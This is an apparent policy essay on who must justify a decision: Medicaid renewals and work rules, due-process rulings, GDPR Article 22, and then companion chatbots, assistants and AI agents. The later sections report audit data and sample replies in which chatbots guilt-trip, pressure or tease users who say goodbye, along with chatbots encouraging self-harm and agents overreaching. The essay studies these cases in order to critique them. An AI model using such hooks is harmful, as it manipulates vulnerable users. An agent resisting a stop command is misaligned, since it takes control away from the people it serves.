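A software error gives cleaner evidence. About 30 states used data to check whether a whole household qualified for renewal, when they should have checked each person separately. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so the records could show that a child qualified but the parent might not. If the parent didn't return the form, the child lost coverage too. After CMS intervened in September 2023, states restored coverage to nearly 500,000 people, many of them children. These people were already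 entitled to renewal from data, but the software wrongly ended their coverage by default when no form was returned.

### The new work requirements

A 2025 law adds a work requirement to Medicaid that is harder to check. MPR News' *U.S. gives states 6 more months to remove people from Medicaid* (2026) explains that, from January 2027, many adults must show that they work or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month or study at least half-time. The requirement applies to the part of Medicaid that most states added for lower-income adults, which covers nearly 20 million people. People caring for a child under 14 and people too medically frail to work are among those exempt. States will have to check people in this part of the program twice a year, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026).

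Under the CMS rule, a state must check the reliable information available to it before treating an enrollee as unverified. If that information shows she meets the requirement, she doesn't have to send anything. Dan Brillman of CMS has said people in this position shouldn't need to hunt for documents, according to Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026).

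If the records aren't enough, the burden moves to the claimant. Suppose her state sends a notice of noncompliance dated 1 March. The rule treats it as received on 6 March unless she shows otherwise, and she then has 30 days to respond, during which her coverage continues. If she doesn't respond, the state must check whether she qualifies for Medicaid on some other basis, tell her about her right to a hearing, and stop her coverage by the end of May. The state must include in its reasons that she failed to make "a satisfactory showing", which applies equally to a full-time worker who never opened the notice and to someone who didn't work.

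New applicants are worse off because they have no coverage to continue. They get the same 30 days, but they bear the loss while the state decides.

The data check also works badly for some of the people the exceptions are meant to protect. According to KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements*, a state can't verify medical frailty from a diagnosis alone, because it also has to consider how far the condition limits a person's ability to work. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that she can declare her own condition if the state's data can't settle the matter, but only until January 2028 and generally only once. After that, she will need medical records or a doctor's certificate. A sick person may therefore have to do more paperwork than a healthy one with a regular job.

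Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement in May 2026, eight months early. Of the people subject to the requirement and due for renewal in July and August, more than nine in ten qualified. The state refused to renew coverage for 533 people, of whom only 43, or 8%, had failed to meet the requirement itself. Most of the others hadn't shown that they were working or exempt. The early figures don't show how many of them would have qualified, and the state doesn't know. *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (Pradhan, 2026) reports that a hospital told Eli McCreary of Omaha he had lost his coverage shortly after doctors diagnosed him with kidney cancer.

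Arkansas had similar problems in 2018. More than 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the state's work requirement. Researchers estimated that over 95% of the people it targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. At first, people could report their hours only through a website that closed at nine every night.

On 13 November 2026 CMS let states wait until July 2027 before they remove anyone or refuse coverage over the Medicaid work requirement, though states must still check people from January. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reports that states must choose by 11 December. About a dozen have said they will use the extra time, while Iowa has said it won't. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to roll back the requirement. A federal court in Boston has ruled that it shouldn't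 bind medically frail people.

The delay lets states check their software's results against the facts before anyone loses coverage. A state that takes the delay should call a random sample of the people it would have removed and find out how many qualified.

### When the law makes the agency go first

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court decided that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. New York City already gave recipients a week's notice, let them object in writing and offered a full hearing after payments stopped. The Court ruled that this was not enough, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while she waited. Recipients must get notice with detailed reasons, a chance to speak and to question witnesses against them, and a decision based on the evidence, made by someone impartial. The Court also doubted that many recipients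 could make their case effectively in writing.

Federal rules apply the *Goldberg* standards to Medicaid hearings. Someone who asks for a hearing in time generally keeps her coverage until the decision, though the state may try to recover the cost if she loses. In 2019, a federal appeals court also relied on the right to notice and a hearing when it let people accused through MiDAS pursue a claim against officials.

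Six years after *Goldberg*, the Court limited its reach in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge received disability benefits. The agency sent him a questionnaire, collected medical reports, told him it thought his disability had ended and let him reply in writing. It offered him a hearing only after his payments stopped. The Court upheld this procedure after weighing three factors: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost.

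The comparison resembles the earlier one between a handoff and an error. Let *r* be the reduction in the chance of a mistake, *L* the loss from one, and *c* the cost of the safeguard for each case. The safeguard is worth having when

*r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that checking payroll records costs a state $5 per renewal and lowers the share of people it wrongly removes from 6% to 2%. If wrongly losing coverage costs someone $1,000, the $5 check prevents an average of $40 of harm per renewal. The Court didn't reduce its test to a formula, and some of what a hearing protects, such as dignity, is hard to value in dollars. But the factors explain why the two cases came out differently. Disability benefits don't depend on being poor, so the Court expected Eldridge to lose less than a welfare recipient would. It also thought doctors' reports were less prone to error than judgments about a person's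 honesty.

Both estimates were open to doubt. People in Eldridge's position typically waited more than a year for a final decision, and Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the family had lost its home and furniture. The parties also disagreed about the reversal rate. Reviewers reversed 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions, but only 3.3% of all decisions. If people mainly appeal against mistakes, the 58.6% figure overstates the risk of error. But many wronged people may never appeal, in which case 3.3% understates it. After MiDAS, it would be reckless to use the lower figure without checking a sample of the cases nobody appealed.

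### What Article 22 adds

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Benefits agencies will mostly need the last exception, so how well claimants are protected depends heavily on national law.

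An agency can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve the software's result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company scoring people's creditworthiness for banks was itself making an automated decision if a bank drew strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that caseworkers almost always follow could count as the decision.

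In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a telephone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be adequate. For the woman with the A$5,850 debt, that explanation would have been that she owed nothing if her job ended before her claim began.

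In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member governments dropped the change, so the existing wording may well survive.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell the person affected and let her comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Organisations used to need an exception to decide this way, but now the person usually has to object. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, including health data, so they should cover many decisions about disability benefits.

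### The agencies' case

Benefits agencies have better reasons than banks do for asking people to justify themselves. They spend public money and can lose a lot of it through mistakes in claimants' favour. Michigan's unemployment agency paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic, according to the Detroit Free Press article *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*. The same agency's MiDAS system had falsely accused tens of thousands of people a few years earlier, but that is not a reason to stop looking for fraud.

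Keeping people enrolled by default also has a cost. CMS (2025) argues that states that guarantee coverage for a fixed period may pay for people who no longer qualify. Supporters of the work requirements expect them to save $300 billion over ten years, though some of that saving will come from eligible people losing coverage.

The law also generally expects claimants to show that they are eligible. O'Connor's opinion in the school case put the burden of persuasion on the side seeking relief, and someone who applies for a benefit is seeking relief. Claimants often have the best information too. A government database is unlikely to record that someone spent 20 hours last week volunteering at a food bank.

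These are good reasons to make claimants supply facts, but not to make them refute an inference that the agency hasn't explained. A duty to supply a fact is fair if the claimant knows it or can find it easily, the agency can't get it with less trouble, and she can tell why it matters.

| What the agency asks | Is it fair? |
|---|---|
| How many hours did you volunteer last month? | Yes. She knows, and the agency probably can't find out alone. |
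| Your employer reported wages for March, but you told us you had no work. When did your job end? | Yes. The question contains the reason for it, and she can answer with a date. |
| Send your payslips from six years ago, or we will use your average income. | No. The agency can ask the employer, and the average doesn't show what she earned each fortnight. |
| Did you intentionally give false information? | No. It asks her to answer an accusation without the evidence behind it. |

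The burden should also depend on what the agency is trying to do. An agency can reasonably require a new applicant to produce basic evidence of eligibility. But when it claims that someone owes a debt or committed fraud, the agency is the side seeking something, so it should bear the burdens of both production and persuasion.

Agencies may not have the staff time to ask employers for old payroll records. That is a reason to investigate fewer debts, starting with the largest and best supported, but it isn't evidence that claimants owe the rest.

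### Designing the review

Software can still find most of the cases that need attention. The process below lets it do so without letting it decide against anyone.

1. Check the agency's records, and any it can demand from others, before asking the person for anything. Check each person separately, even if several live together.

2. If the records show that she qualifies, renew or approve the claim. If they conflict with what she reported, open a question instead of a debt.

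3. Explain the conflict with the actual figures and describe what would resolve it. She should be able to reply by phone, on paper, online or in person, and to ask the agency to get a record that she can't.

4. Make sure the question reaches her. The agency should use at least two channels, and no deadline should start from a message in an online account that she hasn't opened.

5. Have a trained employee make any decision against her, using evidence beyond the average or score that raised the question. If she stays silent after real attempts to reach her, the agency may eventually stop a continuing benefit because it can't confirm that she qualifies. It should never treat silence as proof of fraud.

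6. Keep paying until that decision, except where there is strong evidence that an impostor is collecting the money.

7. When someone wins a review, look for everyone else with the same mistake.

For the Australian example, the message in the third step might read:

> Your employer reported that you earned A$26,000 between July and June. You told us that you earned nothing from January to June, when we paid you A$6,500. If your job ended before January, both are correct and you owe nothing. Please tell us when it ended, or ask us to check with your employer. You don't have to pay anything while we check.

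She can answer with one date. If she still has a payslip, she can send it, but the review doesn't depend on it.

The sixth step will sometimes cost the public money, and the rule for disputed posts gives a rough idea of when that is worthwhile. Suppose that paying an ineligible person costs $20 a day, and cutting off an eligible one costs her $80 a day once she misses rent or goes without medicine. The agency should then stop payments early only if the chance that she is ineligible exceeds 80/(80 + 20), or 80%. The state later reviewed findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and upheld only 7% of them.

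The seventh step matters most for people who never appeal. An agency should record the cause of every reversal, search its files for other decisions with the same cause, and correct them without waiting for the people affected to ask. When the Australian tribunal first rejected an averaged debt, the department could have searched for every other debt it had calculated the same way.

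## Letting people end a conversation with an assistant or companion

Someone who wants to end a conversation with a chatbot only wants it to stop. She isn't asking the operator for money, a decision or an employee's time, so it has much less reason to keep her than a bank or a benefits agency would. But many companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, earn more from people who keep talking, so their operators may still want to keep her there.

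Most people close the window without saying goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched about 25,700 chatbot conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". Depending on the chatbot, 12% to 23% of conversations contained one. The share rose with the length of the conversation and exceeded half in some of the longest. The people who say goodbye therefore tend to be the most involved users, and their goodbye signals to the app that they are about to leave.

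### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular companion apps, using the language model GPT-4o to play the user. GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
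|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that push the user to answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Writes as if the user can't leave without its permission | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't sent one | 3% |

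(The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have counted under more than one tactic.)

| App | Manipulative replies | Shows ads | Sells premium features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The score for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can answer a goodbye without any of these tactics. How an app earns money seems to matter, but it can't fully explain the differences, because Chai earns money in the same ways as PolyBuzz and had less than a quarter as many manipulative replies.

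The audit doesn't show whether anyone at these companies wanted the tactics. A developer might have written them into a chatbot's instructions, or the model might have picked them up in training. Some may also be part of a story. The researchers chose popular characters at random on three of the apps, and a jealous vampire who grabs the user's arm could be playing a role that his fans enjoy. But a user who writes that she is logging off is talking about leaving the app, and the character can say good night and let her go without breaking the role.

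### Whether the tactics work

To find out whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 US adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4, then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. The experiment did not test ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

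In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The last column below comes from that experiment, which used a plainer neutral reply.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
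| Coercive restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did. The most effective reply withheld something from the user. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, this reply worked about as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't seem to depend on a bond between the user and the chatbot.

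De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply and tested which feelings could account for the extra chatting. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of it. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the withheld message. Anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five tactics, but not the extra time, perhaps because annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Participants reported these feelings after the chat, so those who had stayed to hear Jessie's news might have remembered being more curious than they were. But the five-minute and 15-minute experiment also suggests that curiosity mattered more than enjoyment, since the withheld message raised average curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment about the same.

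The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant answered a manipulative reply. About three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One participant, told that Jessie existed solely for them, answered, "you're going to stop existing lol". Another, who received the coercive reply, offered to come back after 8 p.m.

The experiment has limits that matter when applying its numbers. Participants chose one of three scripted goodbyes after a message told them their required time was up, rather than deciding to leave on their own. The instructions told them to wait for Jessie's answer and mentioned that they could keep chatting. A pop-up then asked anyone who clicked "End Conversation" to confirm. Everyone went through the same steps, so the differences between the replies are real, but someone who needed to leave might ignore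 Jessie's attempts to keep them talking. The participants were also paid adults who met Jessie once, so the experiment can't show how a year of such goodbyes affects a lonely user or a teenager.

The figures for quitting come from people who imagined using an app, so they are weaker evidence than the figures for time. They still suggest that clingy and threatening replies put people off and make them more inclined to complain about the app to others and to hold the company liable. The withheld message held people longest and did no measurable damage on any of these points, although participants recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that watches its reputation will therefore probably remove the clingy and threatening replies but keep the withheld message.

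### When an ordinary assistant won't stop

The audit didn't cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but people also use them for company and comfort. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who used such assistants for emotional support at least once a week. Several had tried to stop a conversation and felt that the assistant resisted. One told it to shut up. Another told it that the conversation was over and that it should ask no more questions, but it still replied, "Okay, I won't bother you". A third noticed that every chat ended with a series of questions and compared this to social media.

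Vecchione and colleagues conclude that "the burden of ending the interaction falls entirely on users", and they describe the exit behaviour as engineered. The interviews support the first point better than the second, because an assistant that must answer every message will always send the last message, even if nobody designed it to keep people talking. The 18 participants already relied on a chatbot for support, so their experiences don't show how common the problem is.

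An app can easily let the user have the last word. After they say goodbye, it can show a tick to confirm that it received the message and send nothing else. It should also not send notifications inviting them to return unless they have asked for them, because a message an hour later reopens a conversation they have ended.

### Which messages precede long conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of message precede unusually long conversations. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and used a language model to label the messages. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued longer after the chatbot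 claimed to be sentient or gave the user's ideas grand significance.

Moore and colleagues warn that they found only correlations, so these findings don't establish that chatbots keep people in conversations. A user who is in love with a chatbot may both write romantic messages and stay for hours, whatever it replies. The user may also start the romance, since the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had. And a single romantic conversation of 1,000 messages can contain hundreds of romantic messages, most of them followed by hundreds more messages, even if none of them persuaded the user to stay.

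The sample also makes these explanations harder to separate, because it includes nobody who flirted with a chatbot briefly and then stopped. Only an experiment that randomly varied how the chatbot responded to affection could separate them, and it would be hard to run ethically with vulnerable people. Until one is run, designers can use the findings to decide which conversations to examine first, but not to estimate how much shorter those conversations would be if the chatbot stopped declaring its love.

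### Telling a useful question from a hook

A rule against all questions after a goodbye would be too strict, because the chatbot sometimes needs an answer to do what the user has just asked.

| The user writes | Useful reply | Hook |
|---|---|---|
| "Book me on the 9.15 train. Got to run." | "Single or return?" | "Ooh, who are you going to see?" |
| "That fixes the recipe, thanks. Bye." | "Enjoy it. Let the pan cool before you add the eggs." | "Wait, there's one mistake that ruins this dish." |
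| "I'm off to bed. Thanks for listening." | "Good night. I hope tomorrow is easier." | "Now? I thought we were finally getting somewhere." |
| "Delete my account." | "This will delete your chats. You can download them first." | "After everything we've been through?" |

Two tests separate the middle column from the right-hand one. First, the chatbot may ask a question only if something the user wants can't go ahead without the answer. Second, if it has something worth telling her, it must say it in that reply, so that she can read it and leave. The advice about the pan passes the second test, but would fail if turned into a teaser. This test also covers urgent facts. If she has described chest pain and is about to go, the chatbot should immediately tell her to call an ambulance, not ask whether she wants to hear something important.

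The last row is closely based on a real message. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, quote what Character.AI showed in 2025 to people deleting their accounts. It warned them that they would lose their characters and chats, which is useful to know, and also "the love that we shared", which is an emotional appeal from a company. Shen and colleagues studied 334 Reddit entries about compulsive chatbot use. Some people who want to delete an account are trying to break a habit, and an emotional appeal at that moment could make that harder.

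Follow-up questions are often welcome before a user says goodbye, but one participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study said that the constant questions "really made me spiral worse" when she was upset. If someone has gone over the same quarrel three times, the chatbot could summarise what they have decided and let them decide whether to continue.

A longer conversation with a companion may do lonely users good if they want one, but they can have one whenever they like by not saying goodbye. This weakens the best argument for hooks, which is that they prolong conversations that comfort lonely people. Three quarters of the participants who answered Jessie's manipulative replies repeated that they were leaving, and enjoyment didn't explain why anybody stayed.

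### What the new laws require

By June 2026, 11 US states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Three of these laws differ in how they treat a user's attempt to end a conversation.

| Law | Who gets the extra protection | Limits on replies to a goodbye | Regular reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California (in force since January 2026) | Users the operator knows are minors | None | Every three hours: take a break, and this is AI |
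| HB 2225, Washington (from January 2027) | Known minors, and users of chatbots aimed at minors | No simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment | This is AI: every hour for minors, every three hours for adults |
| SB 1546, Oregon (from January 2027) | Users the operator has reason to believe are minors | No unsolicited distress, loneliness or abandonment, and no attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy | Every three hours: take a break, and this is AI |

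An earlier version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), summarised by the California State Assembly, went further and would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement". That duty is hard to apply, because a helpful answer also encourages people to come back. A rule about how chatbots respond to goodbyes is narrower and much easier to check, since anyone can send a chatbot 200 goodbyes and read the replies.

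The Washington and Oregon rules have a different gap, which is that neither clearly prohibits the teaser that held people longest in the experiment, because it expresses no distress and arouses no guilt. Both clearly prohibit "Please don't leave, I need you!", although that reply held people for less time than the other four manipulative replies and put them off the app. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) might still prohibit the teaser, since it covers manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship and gives its list only as examples. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has no such general clause. To close the gap, a legislator could prohibit a chatbot from answering a goodbye by promising information that it doesn't then give.

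Individuals can sue under all three laws, but not under California's customer service law, AB 1609. In California and Oregon, a person injured by a violation can claim actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington's and Oregon's specific rules on manipulative goodbyes protect only minors, so adults have no claim under them.

California has since added a stricter law for minors, SB 1119, which OpenAI supported and the governor signed on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

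### Whether reminders help

Reminders are the most common duty in these laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists five states that require one every three hours for all users, four that require it only for minors, and two, Connecticut and Washington, that require it every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. There is no good evidence that these reminders work. The Washington legislature's findings detail its concerns about companion chatbots but include no evidence that an hourly notice changes how anyone uses them.

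Notices may do little to help people end a conversation. Many only tell users that they are talking to a machine, which many users already know. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants was in a romantic relationship with a persona he had built. He told it, "I know you're not real", but his heart still beat faster when they talked. A reminder to take a break is more relevant, but one that appears every three hours misses most use. A 16-year-old could talk to a companion for two hours and 50 minutes every evening, almost 20 hours a week, without the service having to show a reminder.

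An operator could easily test whether the timing of a break reminder matters by showing it after 30 minutes to some users and after three hours to others, then comparing how many leave within five minutes and how long they spend on the app that week. It should also check what the chatbot writes next, because the reminder does little good if a message like "You're not going, are you?" then pressures the user to stay.

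### A user in crisis who says goodbye

Suppose a user writes that she can't see a reason to go on, and ten minutes later writes, "Thanks for everything. Goodbye." She may be going to bed, or she may be about to kill herself. This is the one case where the goodbye itself may be a reason not to accept it right away.

If a user writes something that suggests she is in danger and then tries to close the chat, the chatbot should respond even if the danger is unlikely, because she could die if it misses a real warning and an unnecessary message would take only a few seconds of her time. It can tell her that what she wrote earlier was concerning, ask whether she is safe, and give her a direct link to a crisis line. The close button must keep working, and the chatbot must not plead, make her promise anything or bring up its own feelings. If she answers, it can continue the conversation and try to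 connect her with a person.

That aim matters because keeping someone in danger talking to a chatbot doesn't reliably keep them safe. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

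Ending the conversation for a user can also be dangerous. An early draft of an Oregon law would have required a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. Someone who had just confided in the chatbot might then have been left with a phone number and a closed chat. The final law requires a referral and, if the user keeps expressing such thoughts, further help based on clinical best practice. Moore and colleagues note that many of their participants went through repeated crises, so a phone number may not be enough for everyone. They suggest that trained responders could join the chat, so the user wouldn't have to start again with a stranger on another line.

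An operator could abuse this exception by treating every sad goodbye as an emergency. Any concern should therefore be based on something the user has written, not on the fact that she is leaving. The operator should log each use, have clinicians review a sample, and exclude the extra minutes from any metric it uses to judge the product.

### A user who asked not to be let go

A student tells her assistant at seven o'clock, "Don't let me stop until I've written 1,000 words." At half past nine she has written 600 and types, "I'm done for tonight." She gave both instructions, and she meant the first to apply when she wanted to stop early.

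When a user says she is stopping, the assistant should remind her of her goal once: "You've written 600 of the 1,000 words you wanted. Do you want to carry on or stop here?" If she repeats that she is stopping, it should let her. She may have a reason it can't see, such as a headache or a crying child. She can finish tomorrow if letting her go was a mistake, but wrongly holding her takes away control of her evening.

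Some people want an assistant to make it harder for them to leave a conversation, which is reasonable if they set the terms. A user could ask for three reminders before midnight, and the assistant could give all three in the user's own words, without reproach. The user should still be able to cancel the arrangement at any time. An operator can't count a pre-ticked box as such a request, or treat "help me stay focused" as permission to argue.

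### A minor late at night

When a 15-year-old tells a chatbot at one in the morning that she should probably sleep, the right answer is "Good night". A question about her day or a promise of something exciting tomorrow would make it harder for her to go to sleep. If she doesn't mention leaving, the chatbot can suggest it, because adults reasonably set limits for children that they wouldn't set for each other.

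A hard time limit needs an exception for crises. If a young user is describing self-harm when her time runs out, a locked screen would cut her off when she needs help. The limit should end the ordinary conversation but still let her reach a crisis line or, as Oregon's law allows for people under 25, a service staffed by other young people. Alerting a parent will often help too, but not if she is afraid of that parent. A trained person should therefore review such cases before the alert goes out, if the law allows it and the delay is safe.

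The operator may also have a user's age wrong. Many of the laws apply only if the operator knows, or has reason to believe, that a user is a minor, and teenagers lie about their age. MultiState notes that some states avoid age checks by applying certain restrictions to everyone. That approach suits rules about goodbyes particularly well, because it protects a 15-year-old who has registered as 25, and adults lose nothing they need when a chatbot lets them leave.

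## Stopping an AI agent or taking a task back from it

When a companion chatbot lets a user leave, the conversation ends and she has nothing left to finish or undo. An AI agent, however, may already have spent her money by the time she wants it to stop, and stopping it partway through a task can leave her worse off than letting it finish.

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon. At 2.02 p.m. it pays €240 for a flight that is fully refundable until midnight and non-refundable after that. It then places a free hold on a €180 room until 6 p.m. At 2.05, before the agent has paid for the room, she types "stop".

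### Five ways to take back a task

She might mean any of five things.

| What she wants | What happens | Flight | Room | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent starts nothing new but keeps its place | Booked | On hold | Deadlines keep running |
| Stop | The agent ends the task | Booked | Hold lapses at 6 p.m. | She has a flight and nowhere to stay |
| Undo | The agent cancels what it can | Cancelled for a refund | Hold released | She can't get the same fare again |
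| Take over | The agent gives her the details and she does the rest | Booked | On hold for her to pay | She misses something the agent had found out |
| Withdraw access | The agent can't use her card, email or airline account any more | Booked | Hold lapses at 6 p.m. | Nobody cancels the flight unless she does |

Undoing differs from the rest because the agent has to act again. It needs her go-ahead, and it can fail or cost money.

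The order matters too. If she withdraws access first, the agent can't cancel the flight for her. That is fine if she thinks someone has hijacked the agent, because she wouldn't want it to touch her bookings. But if the wedding is off and she still trusts the agent, it should cancel the flight before it loses access. Withdrawing access also has to cover everything the agent set up, such as a card it saved on the hotel's website or a second agent that it gave part of the job to.

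The agent should treat "stop" with no further instruction as a pause, then ask which of the five she wants. If she wants the whole trip cancelled, she loses no money by answering a question first, because she can get a refund until midnight. But if the agent cancels the flight when she only wanted to check a date with her sister, the fare may no longer be available. A paused agent should never resume by itself, but it should warn her before the hold and the refund expire.

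### Halting first and explaining second

A bank's chatbot can explain an identity check before it transfers a customer to a staff member, because the explanation takes a few seconds. An AI agent booking a room has to stop before it explains anything, because it could pay for the room while it explains. If the design puts the burden of justification on the system, the agent also can't require the user to say why she wants to stop.

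Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, would similarly require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown and to treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). An agent that books a hotel after the user has told it to stop would have failed, even if the hotel is excellent. Huxiu's Chinese news report *2026年9月AI巨头呼吁为前沿AI发展减速 微软发布《Humanist AI Code of Conduct》* (2026) adds that a model may not widen its own task.

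Microsoft's code of conduct is still a draft. The company asked for public comments over six weeks and isn't yet using the code to train models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it from 2027. Even if a model follows the code perfectly, that won't help a user whose app has no stop button.

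In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task", as Constantin reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026). He also wants companies to keep the controls on a model's access and actions separate from the model itself. He argues on security grounds that companies should plan for both mistakes and attacks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker.

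For the trip to Lisbon, that means putting ordinary software between the model and the user's card. When she presses stop, the software refuses every new payment, but the model can still write to her. This protects her even if the model misreads "stop" as a comment about the hotel.

Nadella was addressing companies that use AI, so his "authorised person" could be an administrator whom the user has never met. An administrator's power to stop the agent is useful if it goes wrong for thousands of people at once, but it doesn't help a single user who has changed her mind. Someone who delegates a personal task has to be one of the people who can stop it. Huxiu also sees a commercial strategy in Microsoft's position, since the company wants to sell businesses the outside controls their agents will need, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

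### Safe stopping points

Halting immediately is sometimes a mistake. Suppose she had asked the agent to move her flight from Friday to Thursday, and the airline made customers give up the old seat before it confirmed the new one. If the agent halted between those steps, she would have no seat, and a new one might cost her €300. If it finished and she didn't want to fly on Thursday, changing back would cost €60.

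Let *w* be the chance that she doesn't want the result of the current step, *F* the cost to her of finishing it in that case, and *M* the cost of breaking off in the middle. Finishing is cheaper when

*w* × *F* < *M*.

She has just told the agent to stop, so it should assume she doesn't want the result and set *w* to 1. It should then finish only if *F* is less than *M*. It should therefore finish changing the flight, since €60 is less than €300. It shouldn't pay for the hotel room, because finishing could cost her €180, while stopping would make her lose a free hold.

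The agent shouldn't make this comparison for the first time after she has said stop. An operator that earns commission on hotel bookings has an interest in finding that every booking is too far along to interrupt. The user should therefore approve the exception before the step begins, in terms as narrow as these:

> While I change your flight, there will be a minute or two when you have no seat. If you tell me to stop during that time, I'll either finish the change or get your old seat back. I won't do anything else, and I'll stop after two minutes whatever happens. If you say "stop now", I'll stop at once.

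The message names one step, explains the danger and sets a time limit, and she can overrule it. The software that controls payments should enforce the same terms by letting the flight change finish and blocking the hotel payment.

A general permission such as "finish what you're doing" would be much riskier, because people aren't good at writing rules for an agent in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote their own permission rules with others who approved actions as they came up. Among the first 94 participants in the analysis, written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the task called for) than approval did. Only 16 of those people wrote rules, so the true gap could be about 10 to 40 points. The rule writers' agents completed at most a few percentage points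 more of the actions the task required.

A designer can often remove the dangerous moment by changing the order of the steps. The agent could place free holds on both the flight and the room before paying for either. If the airline allowed it, the agent could book the Thursday seat before giving up the Friday one. She could then stop the agent at almost any time without losing much.

### What the agent should report

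After an agent stops, it should give the user a report of what it has done, what is still pending and what can't be undone, along with any deadlines.

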